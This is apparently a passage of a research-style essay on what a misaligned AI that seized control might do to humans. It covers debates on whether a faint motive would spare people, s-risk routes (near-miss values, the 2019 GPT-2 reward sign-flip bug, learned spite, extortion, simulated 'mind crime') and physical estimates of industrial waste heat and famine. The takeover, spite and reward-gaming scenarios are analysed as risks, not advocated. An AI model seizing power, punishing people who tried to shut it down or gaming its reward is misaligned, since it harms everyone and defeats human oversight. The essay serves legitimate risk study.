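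Christiano's claim that a tiny preference would be enough therefore holds if "tiny" means tiny compared with everything the AI might ever own, but not if it means tiny compared with a single star. The estimates of what the AI would give up by sparing people are fairly solid, but we can't infer from them which kind of preference training would produce.

### When a small motive would fail

Greenblatt listed three situations in which even the right kind of caring would not save people from an AI's industrial expansion.

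The AI might be impatient. An investor who discounts the future by 3% a year treats a month's delay as a loss of about a quarter of 1%. An AI that did the same would treat that delay as roughly 150 million times worse than if it considered only the galaxies that Ord estimates would be lost. Greenblatt thinks most forms of impatience would also make a takeover less likely, because an impatient AI would gain less from a victory that took years and would be more willing to accept a deal from people in the meantime.

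If several AIs are racing one another, a few days' lead could win one of them a much larger share of the resources, as Christiano argued. Stopping to protect people would then mean giving up far more than a billionth of those resources. Competition could also weaken the AIs' motive to spare people. If AIs design their own successors, the ones best at seizing resources will become the most common, and a faint concern for humans doesn't help an AI seize resources. A single AI with a commanding lead wouldn't face this pressure, and AIs that could make binding agreements might avoid it.

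The AI might also never get around to sparing people. Human organisations are very bad at acting on priorities that are tiny, need few resources and are unrelated to their main work. Greenblatt thinks this is possible but unlikely for an AI, partly because an AI running a vast industrial programme might be better able than a human organisation to handle small tasks.

A slight desire to spare people would also do little to protect them during the takeover, when killing them might give the AI a large advantage. Greenblatt hoped that takeovers would resemble human coups, which usually kill a small fraction of the country's people. Commenters objected that coup leaders show restraint because they want a population to rule and worry about foreign sanctions, and an AI might have neither reason. Greenblatt agreed that indiscriminate killing might help an AI more than it helps a coup leader. Slight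 caring would mainly protect people who are still alive once the AI considers itself safe.

### What an AI might keep alive

"Spared" covers a wide range of outcomes. Greenblatt ranked three by how much the AI would have to give up, and a fourth comes from the exchange between Christiano and Soares. An upload (third row) is a copy of a person's mind that runs on a computer.

| What survives | What the AI has to do | Estimated cost |
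|---|---|---|
| An intact Earth | Do more of its building in space | Under three years' delay, probably under one |
| People in shelters on a ruined Earth | Build the shelters and move everyone into them | Probably under a month's delay |
| Brain scans, stored or run as uploads | Scan people before they die | Perhaps a trillionth of its resources |
| People altered to suit the AI | Change their minds or bodies until it is satisfied | No estimate |

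Combining these with Ord's rate shows how the kind of survival could depend on how strongly the AI is motivated to spare people. A year's delay means losing 200 trillionths of the reachable universe, and a month's delay means losing 17 trillionths. An AI willing to give up a full billionth could leave the Earth intact. One willing to give up 50 trillionths might build shelters, and one willing to give up only a trillionth would keep scans at most. These steps may be less distinct in practice. When a commenter questioned the gap between shelters and scans, Greenblatt said that both kinds of delay seemed small and roughly comparable.

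Keeping people alive in shelters would take far less energy than preserving the biosphere. Yudkowsky calculated that 800 gigawatts would power every human body on Earth, about one part in 250,000 of the sunlight that the planet intercepts. Growing food indoors would take much more, but still a small fraction of what forests and oceans use. Greenblatt suggested that the AI could build at full speed until it had enough industry to make shelters, move people into them, and then finish its construction outside. The plan doesn't require the shelters to be pleasant. An AI that cared slightly about people could keep eight billion of them indoors for the rest of their lives, on a planet with no oceans.

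Being scanned may not count as surviving. Redwood Research counts an upload as a death if the person did not consent to it and would still object after thinking it over, or if the scan is never run. Greenblatt expects that an AI with any motive to run the scans would do so, since it would take so few resources. But an AI that kept them only to sell to aliens could leave them switched off for millions of years. One commenter guessed that many people, especially religious people who hope for an afterlife, would rather die than have an AI upload them and trade them to a zoo.

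An AI might also get what it wants from something that only resembles a person, as people who like animals sometimes make do with a soft toy. The reader who proposed the numbers above thought that if some trace of human-related goals survived in a misaligned AI, it would nearly always lead to crude simulated humans who constantly praised the AI's work. Such faint motives might not be kind. Another commenter suggested that an AI might want to make the Earth as law-abiding as possible, or to fill it with rewarding work for a personal assistant. A goal like these would be a near miss if it made people suffer.

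Soares made a related objection to Christiano, that "caring about what weak creatures want" can mean many different things, most of which don't involve leaving the creatures as they are. If humans met a less advanced alien species, he expects they would try to teach it the meaning of friendship before granting its wishes. Christiano answered that most people would try something else if they saw that the creatures hated their help. Soares said he was less worried about creatures who objected. He argued that people's wishes are not very consistent, so they might agree to each of a long series of changes and end up as something that would have horrified them at the start.

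Soares said the conversation had moved him somewhat towards thinking that a misaligned AI would keep existing humans and warp them in some direction it preferred, instead of killing them. He gave this at least a one-in-a-thousand chance and did not consider it good news.

Consent would not solve the problem, because the AI controls the alternatives. After ruining the Earth, it could offer everyone a choice between a cramped shelter and a far more comfortable life as an upload. Most people might choose the upload. A commenter who raised this case called that "pretty ambiguous consent at best". An upload doesn't age, so anyone who regretted the choice would depend on the AI to end that life.

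## Ways a misaligned AI could cause prolonged suffering

Writers on s-risks have proposed four main ways in which a misaligned AI could make people suffer for a long time. Its goals might be close to human values but wrong in a way that produces suffering, which is called a near miss. It might be spiteful. It might hurt people to put pressure on another AI. Or it might experiment on people or simulated minds to learn something.

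Of these, only spite always involves ill will. Farming is a rough test of whether an indifferent AI would kill people quickly, since most people are nearly indifferent to the animals they eat.

### Farm animals and horses

*Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) cites United Nations figures showing that people killed about 68 billion animals for food in 2012. Many of those animals lived on factory farms. A caged hen suffers for as long as she lays enough eggs to be worth feeding, and her owner spends money on her comfort only if that is profitable. People probably would not have bred her if they had no use for her body.

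So an indifferent owner may kill a useless animal quickly but keep a useful one suffering for years.

Soares replies that people wouldn't stay useful. An AI would stop keeping them once it could make something that did the job better, much as cars replaced horses. Sotala and Gloor report a similar argument from Ben West, who wrote in 2017 that people are generally "not evil, just lazy". Factory farms exist because they are the most efficient way to produce meat. If growing meat from cells became cheaper, people would close the farms out of the same laziness. Machines have already reduced the demand for forced labour in this way.

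But people rode and worked horses for thousands of years before anyone could build a car. Even if Soares is right, an AI could use people until it was able to replace them. That might take a superintelligence only days, while a weaker AI that still relied on human workers might need much longer.

The machines that replaced people might suffer too. Sotala and Gloor point out that pain probably evolved because it guides behaviour, and may be the simplest way to guide it. An AI that built billions of worker robots might give them something like pain if that made them work better. Researchers call such minds suffering subroutines. Nobody knows how simple a program can be and still suffer, so nobody can say whether such an AI would create no suffering minds or more of them than all the animals that have ever lived.

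### Near misses

Brian Tomasik, one of the first people to write about s-risks, argues on his website Reducing Suffering that better alignment research could make near misses more likely before it makes them less likely. An AI whose developers never tried to give it human values might fill the universe with paperclips, but it wouldn't act on a distorted version of those values. Neither would an AI whose developers fully succeeded. The danger is greatest somewhere in between, though Tomasik doesn't claim to know where.

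In his milder example, people ask an AI to fill the universe with happy creatures. The AI tries, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it creates vast numbers of beings with severe depression or anxiety. Most of the victims would be new minds rather than people alive at the takeover. The AI would think it was doing well, so it would have no reason to stop.

An AI might also accurately learn bad values from people who hold them. Sotala and Gloor mention that some people in Victorian London opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because they feared it would give women improper dreams. An AI that gave too much weight to attitudes like these could leave people in pain for the sake of propriety.

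Tomasik's other example is a sign error. Suppose an AI contains a perfect description of human values, *V*, and its makers intend it to maximise *V*, but a stray minus sign makes it maximise −*V*. It would then create as much as possible of whatever people most want to avoid, for as long as it could. A more accurate description of human values would make the result worse.

Tomasik describes a similar mistake from Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign. Hackers sent a fake security warning to her campaign chairman, John Podesta, and an aide asked the technical staff whether it was real. Charles Delavan replied that the email was "legitimate" when he meant to type "illegitimate". The hackers got into the account, whereas a reply of gibberish would have done no harm.

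### The 2019 accident at OpenAI

A sign error has also reversed the training of a language model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) describes training GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to continue passages from books. In one task, labellers picked the most "positive and happy" of several continuations. A second model learned to predict their choices, and the training rewarded GPT-2 for text that this model scored highly. A penalty for drifting too far from its original way of writing was meant to keep GPT-2's output readable.

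Ziegler and colleagues give a formula for what this kind of training would ideally produce. The finished model writes a continuation *y* with a probability proportional to

ρ(*y*) × e^(*r*(*y*)/β)

where ρ(*y*) is the original model's probability of writing *y*, *r*(*y*) is the reward, and β is the strength of the penalty. Take two continuations that the original model was equally likely to write, one with a reward of 2 and the other with a reward of −2, and let β be 1. The trained model writes the better one e⁴ times as often, or about 55 times. If *r* changes sign but the penalty still works, it writes the worse one 55 times as often, in equally fluent English.

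"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" describes a code change that accidentally reversed the sign of the reward during training. Normally this would have produced gibberish, but the text stayed fluent because the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty for diverging from the original language model. Labellers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model quickly learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

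With the correct sign, training on 5,000 human comparisons produced a model whose continuations labellers preferred to the original model's 88% of the time. The bug directed this effective training towards the opposite goal. Nobody was hurt, though, and anyone who read a page of the output would have seen that something was wrong.

The same experiments produced a milder near miss without any bug. Ziegler and colleagues wanted good summaries and told labellers to mark down inaccurate ones. The model learned to copy whole sentences, which made up 71% of the sentences in its summaries of Reddit posts and 98% in its summaries of news articles. Labellers liked the results, probably because copied text is quick to check. This training failure is much more typical than a reversed sign, and it made the summaries dull. An AI can miss its intended goal in many ways, most of which don't involve suffering.

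### How likely is a catastrophic sign error?

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, discussed the accident online and put the chance of a catastrophe of this kind at about 1 in 30,000, give or take a factor of ten. He had estimated about 1 in 3,000 until another commenter argued that developers would notice the error and switch the system off. His estimate is a personal judgement, based mainly on the error having already happened once, in an important system at a major AI company. He expected developers to be more careful in future, but thought this would lower the odds by only about a factor of ten.

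The other commenter put the chance below one in a million for a system that starts out knowing nothing. He had made many sign errors himself, and they usually just stopped the system from learning. He was less sure about a system that already knew a great deal when developers gave it a goal, but he doubted they would build advanced AI that way. GPT-2 falls between these two cases. It could already write when the reward training began, which is why the bug produced fluent text. Developers still commonly train language models on text first and on rewards afterwards.

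Even a tiny probability of a sign error may matter a lot. Tomasik supposes, for illustration, that the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering that an AI could create if it tried. A sign error with a probability above one in a million would then add more suffering, on average, than everything else combined. Kokotajlo's probability estimate is about 33 times higher. But both numbers are guesses, and Kokotajlo's critic warned against acting on a one-in-a-million probability chosen only because smaller numbers feel uncomfortable.

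Such errors may be easy to prevent. One participant in the discussion thought an extra hour reading the code would have avoided OpenAI's bug. Other safeguards include using error-correcting memory and having separate teams write the goal independently.

Yudkowsky's *Separation from hyperexistential risk* proposes designing AIs so that no single error could turn a good goal into its opposite. He uses "hyperexistential risk" to mean an outcome worse than an AI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips.

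Yudkowsky first considered a decoy. Developers could tell the AI that the worst possible event was a particular meaningless string of characters appearing on a piece of paper. If the sign of the AI's utility function flipped, it would cover the universe with paper bearing that string instead of torturing anyone. But he thought this would fail because an AI working properly would realise that nobody would ever write the string unless the AI's own goals mentioned it, so it would delete the decoy when it designed its successor.

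His preferred solution was for developers never to give an early AI a complete description of human values, particularly of the things people consider worse than death. They could set it limited tasks and forbid any side effects they had not approved. If it learned from labelled examples, they could give death and everything worse than death the same label. If its goal were then reversed, the AI would not be directed towards torture in particular.

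The proposal is harder to apply to today's language models, which learn from enormous amounts of human writing, including detailed descriptions of torture. It could still help if developers kept that knowledge separate from the AI's goals, but nobody can yet reliably verify that separation.

### Spite

*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) calls an agent spiteful if, at least in some circumstances, it wants to frustrate others' preferences as an end in itself. This definition covers general malice, hostility to a particular group and the desire for revenge. The paper was written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent s-risks, and describes several ways training might produce spite.

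Repeated competition during training could produce an AI that values its rivals' losses in themselves. Suppose a developer runs two AIs against each other and keeps whichever scores higher. The first is on course for 10 points and its rival for 12. If the first gives up 3 points to lower its rival's score by 6, it wins 7 to 6. A developer who judged each AI by its own score would have discouraged this, because the first AI lowered its own score.

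A real desire for revenge can also be useful to an AI, because other agents are more likely to give in if they believe it will fight even when fighting would badly harm it. AIs that learn by imitating people may also learn spite directly, because people often retaliate when they gain nothing by it. This is one reason hostile replies from current models are hard to interpret.

Spite might also come from lessons that an AI applies too broadly. Suppose a group of AIs learns in training to punish cheaters forever, and the threat is so effective that none of them cheats. They never carry out the punishment, so training never corrects its harshness. Outside training, one of these AIs could inflict that punishment on a person who breaks an agreement with it, even though its developers have never seen it do so.

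The likely victims would be people alive when the AI took over, particularly anyone who had tried to shut it down. Their punishment might never end. Macé and colleagues observe that humans have often taken revenge in ways that make no sense as deterrence, and that various belief systems include eternal torment for sinners.

They also say that vengefulness is common among humans but a general wish to impose large costs on everyone is rare. An AI that learned spite by competing with other AIs might direct it only at them. A spiteful AI could also kill people quickly, because most people want to live and killing them would frustrate most of their preferences. Prolonged suffering requires an AI that specifically wants its victims to know what is happening to them.

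Macé and colleagues suggest judging AIs by their own scores, rewarding them for helping others, removing spiteful examples from the training data and searching for situations that provoke spite. They aren't confident that any of these measures would work. The measures are most useful if alignment fails, but that is when developers have the least control over an AI's goals. Developers would have to predict what motives an AI picks up early in training and how those develop into its final goals.

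### Threats against people

An AI that cares about people is vulnerable to threats against them. Suppose one AI wants to make paperclips and another wants people to be well. The first could threaten to harm people unless the second gave up part of its territory. Sotala and Gloor describe a version in which the first AI creates large numbers of suffering minds to extort the second.

Threats can be worthwhile even if they usually fail. Let *p* be the chance that the target gives in, *g* what the threatening AI would gain, and *c* what it would spend on carrying out the threat. If it commits itself in advance to carrying out any threat that fails, the threat is worth making when

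*p* × *g* > (1 − *p*) × *c*

If *g* is a million units of resources, *c* is a thousand and *p* is only 1%, the left side is 10,000 and the right side is 990. The AI gains resources on average by making the threat, even though it has a 99% chance of hurting people and gaining nothing. The fewer resources it takes to hurt people, the lower the chance of success the AI will accept.

An extortionist also has a reason to make the suffering long, because forty years of torture is a stronger threat than a quick death to an AI that cares about people. Yudkowsky worried about this as well as sign errors, because an AI with a complete description of human values would also contain a description of the most effective threat against it.

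The best defence is a firm policy of never giving in. If *p* is zero, a threat can only waste resources, so an AI that understands the policy has no reason to threaten. This requires a believable policy and a threatening AI clever enough to predict it. Macé and colleagues mention a related problem: a well-meaning AI might be offered worse deals if others thought it was less spiteful, though they expect the effect to be small.

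Extortion also requires particular circumstances. There must be at least two powerful AIs, and one must care about people, so somebody must have partly solved alignment. The other must find threats more useful than fighting or trading. If it threatens simulated minds, it may have to convince its target that they are conscious, which no one knows how to prove. These conditions would be easier to meet with dozens of powerful AIs than with a single dominant one. But those AIs would have a reason to hide what they care about, so an extortionist might not know which to threaten.

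Alignment work can therefore create a danger that would not exist if alignment failed completely. Sotala and Gloor found this problem in their own suggestion of giving an AI a simple fallback goal in case its main goal fails. If the fallback goal were reducing suffering, other AIs could control that AI by creating suffering.

### Experiments and simulated minds

People experiment on laboratory animals without hating them, and an AI might do the same to people. It might study them to learn how they would resist it, how their bodies work, or what other evolved species might be like. Keeping a few thousand people for this would use almost none of its resources, so even a little useful information could be enough reason to do it.

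A misaligned AI might cause suffering in simulations it runs. Bostrom suggested in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that an AI could simulate human minds in enough detail for them to be conscious, put them in different situations to see how they behaved, and then delete them. He called this mind crime. Sotala and Gloor add that an AI might simulate the history of life on Earth to estimate how often intelligence evolves and whether it should expect to meet aliens. If those simulations were detailed enough, they would repeat hundreds of millions of years of animals starving and eating one another.

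Each simulated life might be short, but an AI could run the same one again and again. It could also simulate an enormous number of minds. Sotala and Gloor cite Bostrom's estimate that a single star could power 10²⁵ of them. Even if only one in a million billion were suffering, the victims would outnumber everyone alive today.

It is unclear whether the minds an AI studied would include copies of anyone now living. A general study of human psychology wouldn't need copies of particular people, but an AI that had scanned everyone before they died would already have them and might find it easier to use those than to design new minds.

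The main reason to expect this suffering to end is that experiments stop being useful. Bostrom thought an AI would discard its simulations once it had learned what it wanted from them, and a superintelligence might learn most of it without running any. It would also want its computers for other things, though this reason is weaker if its goal is easy to satisfy. An AI that only wanted to protect a single paperclip would have nearly all its resources left over, and might use them to investigate ever more unlikely threats to the paperclip.

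An AI that experimented on people would also have no reason to cause more pain than the experiments required, but it would have no reason to use anaesthetic either, unless the pain spoiled its results.

### How rare would these outcomes be?

Most possible goals have nothing to do with people. Yudkowsky argues that nearly all simple goals would lead an AI to rearrange the universe and kill everyone in the process, and that an AI would have to select a very specific kind of outcome to produce something worse than death.

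A common way to estimate a goal's probability is to halve it for each extra bit of information needed to describe the goal. If a goal that requires conscious human minds took 200 more bits to describe than a goal about paperclips, it would be 2²⁰⁰ (about 10⁶⁰) times less likely. Nobody knows the actual difference, but it could easily be more than 200 bits.

Developers train AIs on human writing and try to give them goals that involve people, so this is less reassuring than it would be if AIs got their goals at random. When training goes wrong, the AI usually ends up pursuing something related to what its developers wanted, as GPT-2 did when it copied sentences. Once an AI has learned what people are like, a goal about people may take very few extra bits to describe.

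A goal related to people might not require real people. An AI whose goal was to see smiles might cover the universe with microscopic smiling faces that couldn't feel anything. Because humans feature so heavily in training, goals about conscious people are more likely than chance would suggest, but no one has a good estimate of how much more likely, or of how many of those goals would lead to suffering instead of happiness.

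The counting argument also applies only to what an AI ultimately wants. It is a good argument against spite and sign errors, but it does little to rule out threats and experiments, because an AI that wanted only paperclips could use either to get more of them. Yudkowsky and Soares's point that hurting people is rarely efficient is a better argument against threats and experiments.

Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) argues against dismissing the whole category just because each scenario sounds unlikely. If ten independent scenarios each have a 1% chance, the chance of at least one happening is almost 10%. The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't support the 1% figure. Ten scenarios as unlikely as Kokotajlo's sign error would have a combined chance of only about 1 in 3,000. The scenarios also aren't independent. If a single AI controls everything,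 extortion becomes less likely, and so does any spite that depends on AIs continuing to fight one another.

Tomasik himself doubts that near misses, in which an AI has slightly distorted human values, are the worst danger overall. Such an AI might still avoid causing the most extreme agony because it would have learned that people consider it terrible. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would have no such restraint if its calculations required simulating creatures in unbearable pain.

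## Physical estimates of how long industrial expansion would take to kill

An AI could kill everyone without intending to harm anyone. In his informal notes for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if AIs in full control had no reason to keep people alive, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion and perhaps because the AIs boiled the oceans. That sounds slow, since people have burned fossil fuels on a large scale for about two centuries and warmed the planet by only about 1.4 °C. Anyone who expects an indifferent AI to kill quickly in this way has to explain why its industry would change the planet much faster than ours has.

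How long industrial expansion would take to kill people depends mostly on how quickly the AI's industry doubles in size. Ten doublings would make it about a thousand times larger, which would take ten months if it doubled every month and three centuries if it doubled every thirty years.

### How fast could industry double?

Abbot and Malani (2025) calculate in *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* that the world's power consumption grew by about 2% a year between 1965 and 2020, a rate at which it doubles every 34 years. In their 2025 essay *The industrial explosion*, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argue that AI and robots could greatly speed up this growth, because a shortage of human workers would no longer hold factories back.

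Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, has made a more detailed estimate. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, started from US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. His calculation has three steps:

1. Replace every worker with robots and computers, and add these to what each industry has to buy.
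2. Put all output into more mines, factories, power stations and robots, in whatever proportions give the fastest growth.
3. Work out how long this economy takes to produce a second copy of itself.

The estimate is about a year, assuming production methods from 2017 and no new inventions. It changes little if the robots and chips are ten times as expensive. Today's economy grows much more slowly, mainly because people consume about four-fifths of what they produce and because extra factories are no use without workers to run them.

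An AI would have to start from today's economy, which has too many shops and offices and too few machine tools for rapid industrial growth. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and about two more to double again. In *The AI industrial explosion, part 4*, he identifies energy production as the tightest bottleneck with current technology. This bottleneck matters here because an economy's heat output depends on its energy use, not its number of robots.

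Growth could be faster than this. In *The AI industrial explosion, part 3*, Binder left out the parts of the economy that exist only for human workers, such as offices. He also allowed cheaper machines that wear out sooner and older methods that need more labour but less equipment. The estimated doubling time fell to four to eight months. A commenter had earlier estimated about five weeks by assuming machines a fifth of the normal size, since many industrial processes run faster at smaller scales. Under Davidson and Hadshar's essay, another commenter noted that fruit flies can double their total mass in one to three days and suggested that an AI might grow its first robots from living tissue.

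Growth could also be slower. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, found that output of existing kinds of robot doubles about every three years on average. Judging by wartime production, they thought a huge jump in demand could cut this to between 10 and 16 months for established types such as robotic arms and drones. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. Some of Binder's readers also doubted that chip production could double every year. He replied that chips are only a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, so such an economy could build extra chip factories to make up for the delay.

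These estimates conflict less than they seem to. Denain and Rivière assumed that human engineers and workers would run the expansion, and mostly left out robots that build more robots. Binder calculated how fast an economy could grow once robots do all the work. An AI that seized power tomorrow would start in conditions like those Denain and Rivière describe and might reach Binder's a few years later. A doubling time of one month would require technology that nobody has, though a superintelligence might invent it.

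### How much waste heat would warm the Earth

Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. The Earth sheds heat by radiating it into space, and the amount it radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature. Let *f* be the waste heat from industry divided by the sunlight that the Earth absorbs. Once the temperature has settled, the Earth will have warmed by about

255 × ((1 + *f*)^0.25 − 1) kelvin

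One kelvin is the same size as one degree Celsius. The 255 is the temperature, in kelvin, at which the Earth radiates to space. The ground is about 33 degrees warmer because the atmosphere traps heat.

*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) puts humanity's energy use at 633 exajoules a year, or about 2 × 10¹³ watts, and the sunlight Earth absorbs at about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts, so *f* is now about 1/6,000. To raise it to 0.1, industry would have to use about 600 times as much energy as today. That takes slightly more than nine doublings, since 2⁹ is 512.

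The oceans would delay the warming. Heating the top 100 metres of the sea by one degree takes about 1.5 × 10²³ joules, and the surface takes roughly two and a half years to get most of the way to its new temperature. If waste heat doubles every year, the sea surface will have warmed by a little over a third of what the formula gives, and it will take about one and a half more doublings to make up the difference. If waste heat doubles every month, the surface will have warmed by only about a twentieth of the formula's figure, and it will take about four and a half more doublings.

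| Waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Doublings from today | Eventual warming | If energy use doubles every year | If it doubles every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 | 0.6 K | 6 years, or 7 with the ocean delay | 6 months, or 10 with the delay |
| 10% | 9 | 6 K | 9 years, or 11 with the delay | 9 months, or 14 with the delay |
| 100% | 13 | 48 K | 13 years, or 14 with the delay | 13 months, or 17 with the delay |

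Binder's slow start would add about four years to the times in the yearly column. If energy use doubled every three years, as robot output does now, 6 K of warming would take about 30 years. If energy use kept growing at recent rates, it would take about three centuries.

The ocean delays warming less on land than at sea, because soil and rock store little heat. Most factories would presumably stand on land, so people living near them would feel the warming first.

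The formula is crude but works fairly well for small amounts of heat. In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Balbi and Lingam (2024) tested a similar formula against climate simulations of the heat that industry might release over the United States and western Europe by 2100. Their formula gave 0.36 K of warming, and the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 K. *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society* (2014) estimates that beaming an extra 4% of solar energy down to the Earth's surface would warm it by 3 °C, which also fits the formula.

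The table is probably too optimistic for larger amounts of waste heat. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. Past a certain point, the planet can no longer radiate heat as fast as it receives it, and it keeps warming until the oceans have evaporated. This is called a runaway greenhouse. Abbot and Malani report that it begins when sunlight increases by 10% to somewhat more than 21%, depending on the climate model. If waste heat acts like extra sunlight, an industry with *f* at 0.1 or 0.2 could start it.

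Nachtrieb and Smith list the world's remaining coal, oil, gas and uranium. At *f* = 0.1, an AI would use all of it in about 20 months. After that, it would need something like fusion or sunlight beamed down from space. By their estimate of the heavy hydrogen in seawater, fusion plants could run for about four million years even at *f* = 1. Burning coal in the meantime would also heat the planet, so the real dates would be earlier than those in the table. Six yearly doublings powered by coal would emit about twice as much carbon dioxide as humanity ever has.

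Solar panels on the ground would produce much less extra heat, since sunlight warms the ground anyway. Balbi and Lingam calculate that they add at most about 30% as much heat as fusion or fossil fuels would for the same energy. An AI could also avoid the problem by moving its industry into space, as Abbot and Malani point out.

### When the heat would start to kill

Humans cool themselves by sweating, which works badly in humid air. Scientists measure the combined effect of heat and humidity with the wet-bulb temperature, the reading on a thermometer wrapped in a damp cloth. At a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C, even a healthy person resting in the shade with plenty of water will overheat and die within hours. In laboratories, healthy young volunteers have begun to overheat at around 31 °C. The hottest humid places on Earth rarely get above that today.

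Several degrees of warming would therefore make parts of the tropics deadly on their worst days. Balbi and Lingam cite Sherwood and Huber's 2010 proposal that 12 K of warming could make large parts of the Earth uninhabitable for humans and most other mammals. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications* (2018) also takes about 12 K as the limit for survival. That much warming corresponds to *f* = 0.2, only one doubling after *f* = 0.1.

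If the AI's industry kept doubling every year, the world would spend only about a year between 6 K and 12 K of warming, so people would have little time to move towards the poles. Those with air conditioning could survive longer if the AI left them the electricity to run it.

Crops would fail before most people overheated. Yields of wheat, maize and rice fall by several per cent for each degree of warming, and faster if a heatwave hits during flowering. Balbi and Lingam also cite modelling by Strona and Bradshaw in which a rapid rise of about 6 K was enough to cause a global collapse of biodiversity, because heat-tolerant species depended on less tolerant ones.

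### Would the oceans boil?

Industrial expansion probably would not boil the oceans away while anyone was alive. The oceans contain about 1.35 × 10²¹ kilograms of water. Heating a kilogram of seawater from 4 °C to 100 °C takes about 0.4 million joules, and turning it to steam takes another 2.3 million. Boiling the oceans away would therefore take about 3.6 × 10²⁷ joules.

At *f* = 1, industry releases 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of heat. Even if all of it went into the oceans, they would take about 140 years to reach boiling point and about 950 years in total to boil dry. The table shows 48 K of surface warming at the same level of industry, most of it within a few years. Everyone outside a cooled shelter would therefore die centuries before the oceans boiled dry.

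The 950-year figure assumes that the AI stops expanding at *f* = 1. If it kept expanding, it could release the same energy after nine or ten more doublings, which might take only another decade. By then its industry would give off hundreds of times as much heat as Earth receives from the sun, and its own machines might not survive on the surface. Unlimited growth on Earth would probably boil the oceans eventually, but people would die well before that happened.

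### Land and sunlight

An AI that relied on solar panels could starve people by covering farmland, without warming the planet much. Sunlight at ground level averages a little under 200 watts per square metre, counting nights and clouds, and ordinary panels turn about a fifth of it into electricity. If energy use doubled eight times from today's level, the panels needed to supply it would cover all the land on Earth. The AI might begin with deserts, but once they were full, it would need the farmland too within two or three more doublings.

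Capturing the sun's whole output, as Soares imagines, would take far longer. By Nachtrieb and Smith's figures, the sun gives off about 19 trillion times as much energy as humanity uses, so energy use would have to double 44 times. A swarm of collectors around the sun would block 1% of the Earth's sunlight after about 37 doublings and 10% after about 41. If the AI's industry stayed on Earth, heat would make the planet unlivable some 30 doublings before the sky noticeably darkened. Lost sunlight would be the main danger only if the AI moved into space early or deliberately shaded the Earth.

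The formula for waste heat also works for dimming, with *f* negative. Losing 10% of the absorbed sunlight would eventually cool the Earth by nearly 7 K, slightly more than the difference between today and the last ice age. Losing 20% would cool it by about 14 K. Because the swarm grows by doubling, it would go from blocking a tenth of the light to blocking nearly all of it in little more than three doublings. If it doubled every year, harvests would get worse for several years before they stopped, but if it doubled every month, the world could go from an ordinary growing season to permanent darkness in less than a year.

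If all sunlight vanished at once, photosynthesis would stop immediately. Air over the middle of the continents would cool by about 2 °C a day at first, so most inland places would be below freezing within a week or two. The top 100 metres of the sea would cool by only about 2 °C a month, which would keep coasts and islands warmer for a while. People with heating and shelter would be more likely to run out of food than to freeze, and few of them would freeze in the first month.

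### How long the food would last

The world usually has around 850 million tonnes of grain in storage at the end of a season. One person can live on about 0.6 kilograms a day, so eight billion people would need nearly five million tonnes a day. If they shared the grain equally and fed none of it to animals, it would last almost six months. Eating the animals would add some weeks.

People wouldn't share food stocks equally. About half of those stocks are in China, and many poor countries hold very little. Sharing also depends on ships, lorries and fuel, which an AI might have taken for its own use. People would start dying within weeks in countries that import most of their food, while farmers and people who had hoarded supplies might live for years.

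Research on nuclear winter gives some idea of how quickly people would starve if an AI's solar collectors blocked sunlight. Smoke from burning cities would also block sunlight, ruining harvests around the world. Climate and crop modellers estimated in 2022 that a full-scale war between the United States and Russia could cause more than five billion people to starve within about two years. In their simulations the smoke gradually cleared over the following decade, so survivors who found enough food for those years could farm again, but an AI's collectors would stay in place and keep blocking the light.

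A healthy adult with water but no food usually lives for about two months. In past famines, most people had a little food, so they took longer to die. Many died of infections such as typhus and dysentery that a well-fed person might have survived. Young children and old people generally died first.

Hunger could also come before any damage to the climate. Binder's doubling time of one year assumes that the economy puts all its output into growth, which would leave no food, medicine or fuel for people. An indifferent AI in control of the world's industry would have no reason to keep supplying them. If half of output went to other uses, Binder's economy would double every 20 months. Feeding people would take much less than half, so it would slow growth by less than that.

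This makes the yearly column of the heat table a rather odd forecast of deaths. An AI that grew as fast as it could would probably starve most people in the first year or two, roughly a decade before the heat became lethal. Waste heat would mainly threaten people whom the AI was still feeding or who could feed themselves.

### Would people fight back?

One critic of Greenblatt's essay thinks people would rarely die just as a side effect of industry, because if they learned that the oceans were going to boil, they would fight desperately. Either they would defeat the AI before it gained a decisive advantage, or it would exterminate them to remove the threat. For people to die only as a side effect, the AI would have to disarm everyone almost instantly. It would also have to care about them enough to choose a bloodless takeover when a violent one was probably easier, but not enough to mind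 killing billions of them later.

The same critic expects a conflict to cause either relatively few deaths or nearly total extinction, by analogy with pandemics, wars and airliner accidents. In a pandemic, hospitals keep deaths down until they are overwhelmed, and then deaths rise sharply. An army can protect civilians from a genocidal enemy until it loses. Most airliner accidents kill nobody, about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill a third or half of the passengers.

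People would probably fight if they understood what was happening in time, but the physical estimates suggest that they would see the damage too late. After six doublings, waste heat would have warmed the Earth by about half a degree, which few people would notice, while the AI's industry would already be 64 times the size of today's economy. To have a chance of winning, people would have to act on a forecast several years before the heat hurt them, which they have not done very effectively with climate change. Hunger would provoke them much sooner, but starving people without fuel or electricity would pose little threat to an AI that controlled both.

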